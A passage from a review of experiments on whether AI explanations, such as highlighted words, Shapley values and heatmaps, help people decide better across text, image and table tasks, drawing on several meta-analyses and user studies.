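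Berger and colleagues conclude that the tree beat explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons, but they used a lenient standard, counting a win whenever the tree was more likely than not to be ahead by over one point. Seven of the 11 wins came from the sentiment tasks, where the 95% interval included zero in every comparison with highlights. Another three were against hotel-review displays that gave no predicted label, so those participants had no advice to follow.

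The tree also takes more human work, since it needed a second person for 49% of hotel reviews, 30% of beer reviews and 22% of book reviews. Part of its advantage may come from this extra human judgement, because the people who received advice worked alone. In live use, the second person would probably know that the first person and the AI had disagreed, and might judge differently as a result.

The gains come from using more of the AI's correct answers. Across the ten datasets, people who disagreed with correct advice adopted it only 34% of the time, while the tree's tie-breaker chose it 71% of the time. But the tie-breaker rejected wrong advice in only 47% of disagreements, compared with 80% for people. When the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice and 17 points less accurate than people working alone. The tree would therefore be the wrong choice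 for a site that keeps human moderators mainly to catch the classifier's errors.

To explain these patterns, Berger and colleagues borrow two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise. Let H be the rate at which people accept correct advice that they initially disagreed with, and F the rate at which they accept wrong advice. The function z converts each rate into a position on the normal curve:

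- discrimination = z(H) − z(F)
- bias = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A discrimination of zero means that people accept good and bad advice equally often, and a positive bias means that they tend to reject advice of both kinds. The averages above, an H of 34% and an F of 20%, give a discrimination of about 0.43 and a bias of about 0.63. People were slightly better than chance at telling good advice from bad, and they strongly tended to keep their own answer. For the hotel and sentiment data, the researchers had to infer these rates by comparing people who received advice with people who did not.

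On hotel reviews, where the AI was far better than they were, people could have matched or beaten the tree just by accepting more of the AI's advice. On book reviews, where people and the AI were both accurate, people would have needed to get much better at recognising bad advice. Highlights and other explanations should have helped them do that, but they did not consistently change either discrimination or bias across the datasets.

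## How results for text compare with results for images and tables

Researchers also use feature attributions to explain predictions about images and tables. A heatmap colours the regions of a photograph that most influenced a classifier, and a bar chart shows how much each fact in a table, such as a person's age or education, influenced the prediction. If these displays help people more than highlighted words do, the disappointing results for highlights may be due more to text than to feature attributions in general.

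There are some reasons to expect results to differ between text, images and tables. People still have to read a highlighted text, and the colours may lead them to skip the words that aren't highlighted. They can take in a coloured region of an image at a glance, but the colour doesn't show whether the classifier responded to a shape, a texture or a position. In a table, every fact has a name and a value, so it is clear what each score refers to.

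The fair comparison is again between people who see the prediction with an explanation and people who see only the prediction. Few experiments allow this comparison for more than one kind of data, and the best-known claim about text and tables relies on a different one.

### Scores for the facts in a table

Many displays for tables use Shapley values, which come from game theory. They give each fact in the table a share of the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. Suppose a model's average prediction is a 25% chance of earning more than $50,000. For one woman, her education alone would raise this to 45%, her age alone to 35%, and both together to 65%. Education adds 20 points when it is added first and 30 when it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 25 points. Age gets 15 points, and the two values add up to the full 40-point rise.

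Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested Shapley values in 2020 by asking people to predict incomes from census data. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the results alongside those of other experiments that added something to a bare prediction:

| Task | Added to the prediction | People who saw the addition | Accuracy with prediction alone | Accuracy with the addition |
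|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text: toxic comments | full highlights | 80 | 52.5% | 52.4% |
| Table: income | Shapley values | 9 | 70.0% | 65.5% |
| Table: income | rules | 50 | 70.0% | 73.0% |
| Table: reoffending | rules | 50 | 63.9% | 60.0% |
| Table: insulin dose | rules | 15 | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| Table: insulin dose | similar cases | 15 | 65.0% | 73.0% |
| Image: fat in a meal | similar cases and rules | 65 | 68.0% | 74.0% |
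| Image: dog breed | confidence | 152 | 79.9% | 80.1% |

Only the first two rows show the effect of a feature attribution. The toxicity experiment was large enough to detect a change of 5 points, but only nine people saw the Shapley values. The Shapley result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 13 points to a gain of about 4, so it can't show whether attributions work better for tables than for text.

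The other results for tables vary widely. Alufaisan and Marusich gave people rules called anchors, which list a few facts that determine the model's prediction regardless of the others. For example, an anchor might be that the model predicts a high income for anyone with a degree who works more than 40 hours a week. People scored 3 points higher with the rules when predicting incomes and 3.9 points lower when predicting reoffending. Both tasks used the same form of explanation and the same kind of data, so the difference must come from something else about the tasks or from chance.

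In van der Waa and colleagues' insulin experiment, people chose doses for patients with diabetes. The differences in accuracy look large, but none was significant in the original analysis. People did follow the AI's advice more often when they saw an explanation, whether or not the advice was right. So explanations can persuade people even when every fact has a name and a value.

Nor does it ensure that people will look at the explanation, which they can skip as easily for a short table as for a long text. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, participants judged 15 students from tables of data and often failed to read the explanations in detail. The AI judged 73% of the students correctly, and one round used Shapley values as explanations.

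### Heatmaps on images

Occlusion sensitivity is one way to make a heatmap. A program covers one patch of an image at a time, records how much the model's score for its answer falls, and colours the patches that cause the largest falls. The equivalent method for text deletes words instead of covering patches.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested such heatmaps on visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a grid of shapes with one panel missing, and people choose the panel that completes the pattern.

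In the first experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. The explanation was a heatmap for some puzzles and a paragraph from a language model for others. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. People's confidence barely changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 when they saw the explanation (p = 0.01). These figures combine both kinds of explanation.

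The second experiment put 100 people into five groups of 20. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles. People without help scored 24.6%, and the four groups that saw the AI's answer scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding a heatmap, a written explanation or the probability of each option made no significant difference.

With 20 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The groups also differed in more than whether they saw heatmaps, because the heatmaps came with one model's answers, while the group that saw answers alone got a mixture from two models.

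A heatmap seems poorly suited to these puzzles because it can colour a panel but can't show that each row gains one triangle. A written explanation can state the rule, but people who read one were right on only about 57% of the puzzles. When the AI was wrong, they found the correct answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people who saw probabilities, although the differences between displays were not quite significant (p = 0.055). So putting the relevant property into words was not enough to help people, at least when a fallible language model wrote the explanation.

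Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, tried to show what an image region meant to a classifier by linking it to the training data. Their program finds the most important region of an image and retrieves up to 50 similar training images. From those images, it picks the part that the network represents most similarly to the region, provided that part also mattered to the network. When a classifier mistook a leopard for a cheetah, the display paired three parts of the leopard with matching parts of cheetahs. When a zebra was labeled "fence", the matching parts were blue background and grass, which exposed a pattern unrelated to fences.

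In a user study, these paired highlights gave people a better-calibrated sense of whether the classifier was correct on ambiguous photographs, while similar training images without highlights did not. This is some of the best evidence that marking parts of an input can help people recognise doubtful predictions. However, the study measured how correct a classification felt to people, and the puzzle experiment shows that such feelings may not lead to better decisions.

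The image tasks in the table above tested other kinds of help. Buçinca and colleagues showed people photographs of meals and asked whether the fat content was above a threshold. Accuracy was 46.5% without help, 68% with the AI's prediction and 74% with explanations. People caught more of the AI's mistakes when they saw similar meals, but they preferred and trusted rule-based explanations. The text experiments also showed a mismatch between what people like and what helps them.

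In the dog-breed task by Fügener and colleagues, showing people only the AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 68.1% to 79.9%, and people with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone. Adding the AI's confidence had almost no effect. People can therefore achieve complementary performance on images without an explanation.

### Does explained advice work better on text than on tables?

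Schemmer and colleagues pooled results from nine articles. To combine results from different tasks, they divided each difference in average accuracy by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.1 is a difference of one percentage point.

The measured effect was 0.72 for text and 0.01 for tables, a highly significant difference. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explanations in AI-assisted decisions, describes this as evidence that explainable AI works better on text. But both figures come from comparing people who saw a prediction and an explanation with people who had no help, so they include the effect of the prediction.

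The same meta-analysis contains 11 comparisons with people who saw the prediction alone. Their average effect was 0.07 and not significant (95% interval −0.15 to 0.30). Schemmer and colleagues did not divide these by kind of data, but their published figures and weights allow a rough calculation:

| Kind of data | Effect compared with no help | Effect compared with the prediction alone |
|---|---|---|
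| Text | 0.72 | −0.03 |
| Tables | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Images | not calculated | 0.20 |

The advantage of text disappears once both groups see the prediction. The figures in the last column are too uncertain to rank the three kinds of data. The text figure comes from three displays in a single experiment on toxic comments, and the image figure comes from two experiments, one of which added only confidence.

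The choice of tasks explains much of the original contrast. Seven of the eight comparisons for tables used court records, where the outcome is hard to predict and the AI is only slightly better than people. The eighth used the income task, in which people improved from 64% to 73% with a prediction and rules, an effect of 0.78, which is slightly above the average for text. More than half of the comparisons for text came from the experiments by Bansal and colleagues.

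Liu and colleagues tested people on biographies and on two sets of court records presented as tables. On familiar data, the AI was 20.6 points more accurate than unaided people on biographies, and people who saw its advice with explanations gained about 9.4 points, or 46% of that lead. The same share of the AI's lead on the court tasks would have raised their accuracy by 3.4 and 2.5 points, but it rose by 0.5 points on one and fell by 1.7 on the other. The AI's smaller lead on the court tasks therefore accounts for most of the gap between text and tables in that experiment, but not all of it. People may also have had stronger opinions about defendants than about a stranger's profession.

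### A larger meta-analysis with the opposite ranking

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 370 effects from 106 experiments in 74 papers. Every experiment reported the performance, such as accuracy, of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI help did better than unaided people (effect size 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (effect size −0.23).

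Explanations made no significant difference to either result. The gain over unaided people was 0.62 in experiments with explanations and 0.65 in those without. The kind of data did make a significant difference:

| Kind of data | Number of effects | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of people and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 164 | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| Numbers | 24 | 0.84 | −1.08 |
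| Several kinds | 78 | 0.52 | −0.55 |
| Text | 96 | 0.41 | −0.17 |
| Video | 8 | 0.25 | −0.03 |

Text did much better than tables in the earlier meta-analysis, but it now shows a smaller gain than numbers. The categories don't match exactly, since a court record that lists age, race and type of offence probably belongs in the category for several kinds of data. But that category also shows a slightly larger gain than text. A real advantage for one kind of data should not depend so much on which experiments the researchers include.

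The ranking of data types also depends on whether people with AI help are compared with people alone or with the AI alone. AI help improved people's performance as much on numerical tasks as on image tasks, but on numerical tasks they still did far worse than the AI alone. This would make sense if the AI was much better than people at those tasks. Across all the experiments, people with AI help did better than either alone when people were better at the task (0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues examined each characteristic of the experiments separately, so the apparent effect of data type could partly reflect whether people or the AI were better at the task.

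They did not test whether explanations help more with one kind of data than another. They suspect that some characteristics matter only in combination but had too few studies to check.

### What newer meta-analyses add

Haag (2026), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, provides the best estimate of how much adding explanations to a prediction improves people's performance. It pooled 27 articles on classification tasks and found an effect of 0.09 standard deviations. For feature attributions alone, the effect was 0.11 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.19), or roughly one percentage point if scores have a standard deviation of 10 points.

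Even this estimate may be too high. The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, for example because of poor randomisation or selective reporting. In studies with a low risk, it was 0.05 and not statistically significant.

Haag didn't compare kinds of data either, but the spread of the results is weak evidence against a large difference between images and text. Sampling error could explain only about half of the variation among the 68 comparisons. When Haag removed the five most extreme, sampling error could explain 85% of the remaining variation, and the average effect was still 0.10. If attributions worked much better on images than on text, the remaining results should have varied more. The evidence is weak because removing extreme results always makes the rest look more alike, and the five that Haag removed may include real successes and failures.

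By contrast, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an analysis of generative AI, links explanations to better performance. AI agents searched for experiments, read them and extracted 1,955 effects from 420 papers. Gains over unaided people were larger when the AI explained its answers (p = 0.002) and also varied with the kind of data (p = 0.003).

This does not overturn the earlier results on highlights. The analysis left out simple classifiers, which produced most of the highlights in the text experiments, and explanations from generative AI are often written arguments that add information. It also compared experiments with explanations to separate experiments without them, so the systems with explanations may have been better in other ways. The researchers call these comparisons exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons.

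### Varying the task within one design

Comparisons are more convincing when the same researchers use the same procedure for several tasks. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, did this with the Chicago hotel reviews, satellite photographs and pictures of birds. They set the AI's answers to be right on 22 of 30 cases (73%) in every task, although they told participants it was 90% accurate. Each task had three groups of 25 people: one saw no AI answers, one saw the AI's answers, and one saw the answers with occasional warnings about how often the AI was right on cases of that type.

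| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with answers and warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Satellite photographs | about 90% | 73% | no significant change |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The two image tasks differed from each other as much as from the text task. People were already so good at classifying the satellite photographs that the AI could help little. In the bird task, people who saw only the AI's answer did worse on two similar woodpeckers than people without AI. Those who also saw a warning did not do worse, because they could tell the woodpeckers apart once they knew they had to look.

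With hotel reviews, warnings made people follow the AI more on ordinary cases but did not help them on the cases with a warning. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at deciding when to trust it.

Poor judgement of reviews can't be the whole explanation. On reviews with more than three exclamation marks, participants saw a warning that the AI was right only 20% of the time. Since there were only two possible answers, they could have chosen the opposite of the AI's answer without reading the review. If they had done this whenever they saw the warning and accepted the AI's answer otherwise, they would have got 26 out of 30 right, or 87%. The participants either did not notice this strategy or did not trust it.

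Cabrera and colleagues' experiment shows that results can differ sharply between tasks with the same kind of data, even when the AI's accuracy is fixed. A reader who compares one text experiment with one image experiment could easily mistake a difference between tasks for an effect of the data. The experiment can't show whether heatmaps work better than highlighted words, because it did not test feature attributions.

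Cohen and colleagues followed their visual puzzles with a third experiment on law-school admission questions. Again there were 20 people in each group, and the AI was right on six of ten questions. This time a written explanation helped a great deal:

| Added to the AI's answer | Accuracy | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
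| Probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The language model's explanations helped people whether its answer was right or wrong, so people were not just agreeing with it more often. People were also more accurate than the AI, which scored 60%. The explanations may have helped because people could compare each step of a written argument with the question, whereas in the puzzles they had to translate words back into shapes.

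This is the strongest sign that the task changes what an explanation can do, but the comparison of text with images is confounded. The two experiments recruited separate groups, and a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote the explanations for the puzzles. The law-school explanations may simply have been better. They also didn't highlight any words, so the result doesn't show whether feature attributions suit text.

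In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 participants judged the prices of used cars with AI advice based on both photographs and technical specifications. Some also saw what the AI concluded from each source separately. They followed the advice more when the two conclusions matched, but seeing a conflict did not change their decisions. The researchers had chosen cars for which the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the conclusions matched, so the second kind of data gave people another reason to agree with the AI without helping them find its mistakes.

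### Which differences have support

The evidence suggests that results differ between tasks. They depend on how good people and the AI are at the task, and probably on whether people can use the explanation to check the answer. The evidence does not establish that feature attributions work better or worse on text than on images or tables, because that claim relies on comparing studies with different tasks and AI accuracy. In the best-known case, the comparison group also had no AI.

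The effect on overreliance is just as unclear. Highlights made people miss more toxic comments, explanations made people follow wrong insulin advice more often, and seeing similar meals helped people catch mistakes about fat content. But these studies used different kinds of explanation and different measures, so we can't attribute the different results to the type of data.

The proposed reasons for a difference plausibly describe what can go wrong with each display. Text experiments directly support the concern that highlights discourage reading, but nobody seems to have shown that people neglect the unmarked parts of a text more than the uncoloured parts of an image or the low-scoring facts in a table.

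Researchers could separate the effect of the format from that of the task by presenting the same facts in two ways. One group would read a paragraph about a person's age, education and job, and another would see those facts in a table. Both would get the same prediction, with or without the same Shapley values. If the Shapley values helped more with the table, the difference would be due to the format.

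Such an experiment would need many people because it would have to detect a difference between two small effects. If attributions helped by 0.1 standard deviations more in one format than in the other, researchers would need about 3,100 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A difference of 0.3 standard deviations would require about 350 people in each group.
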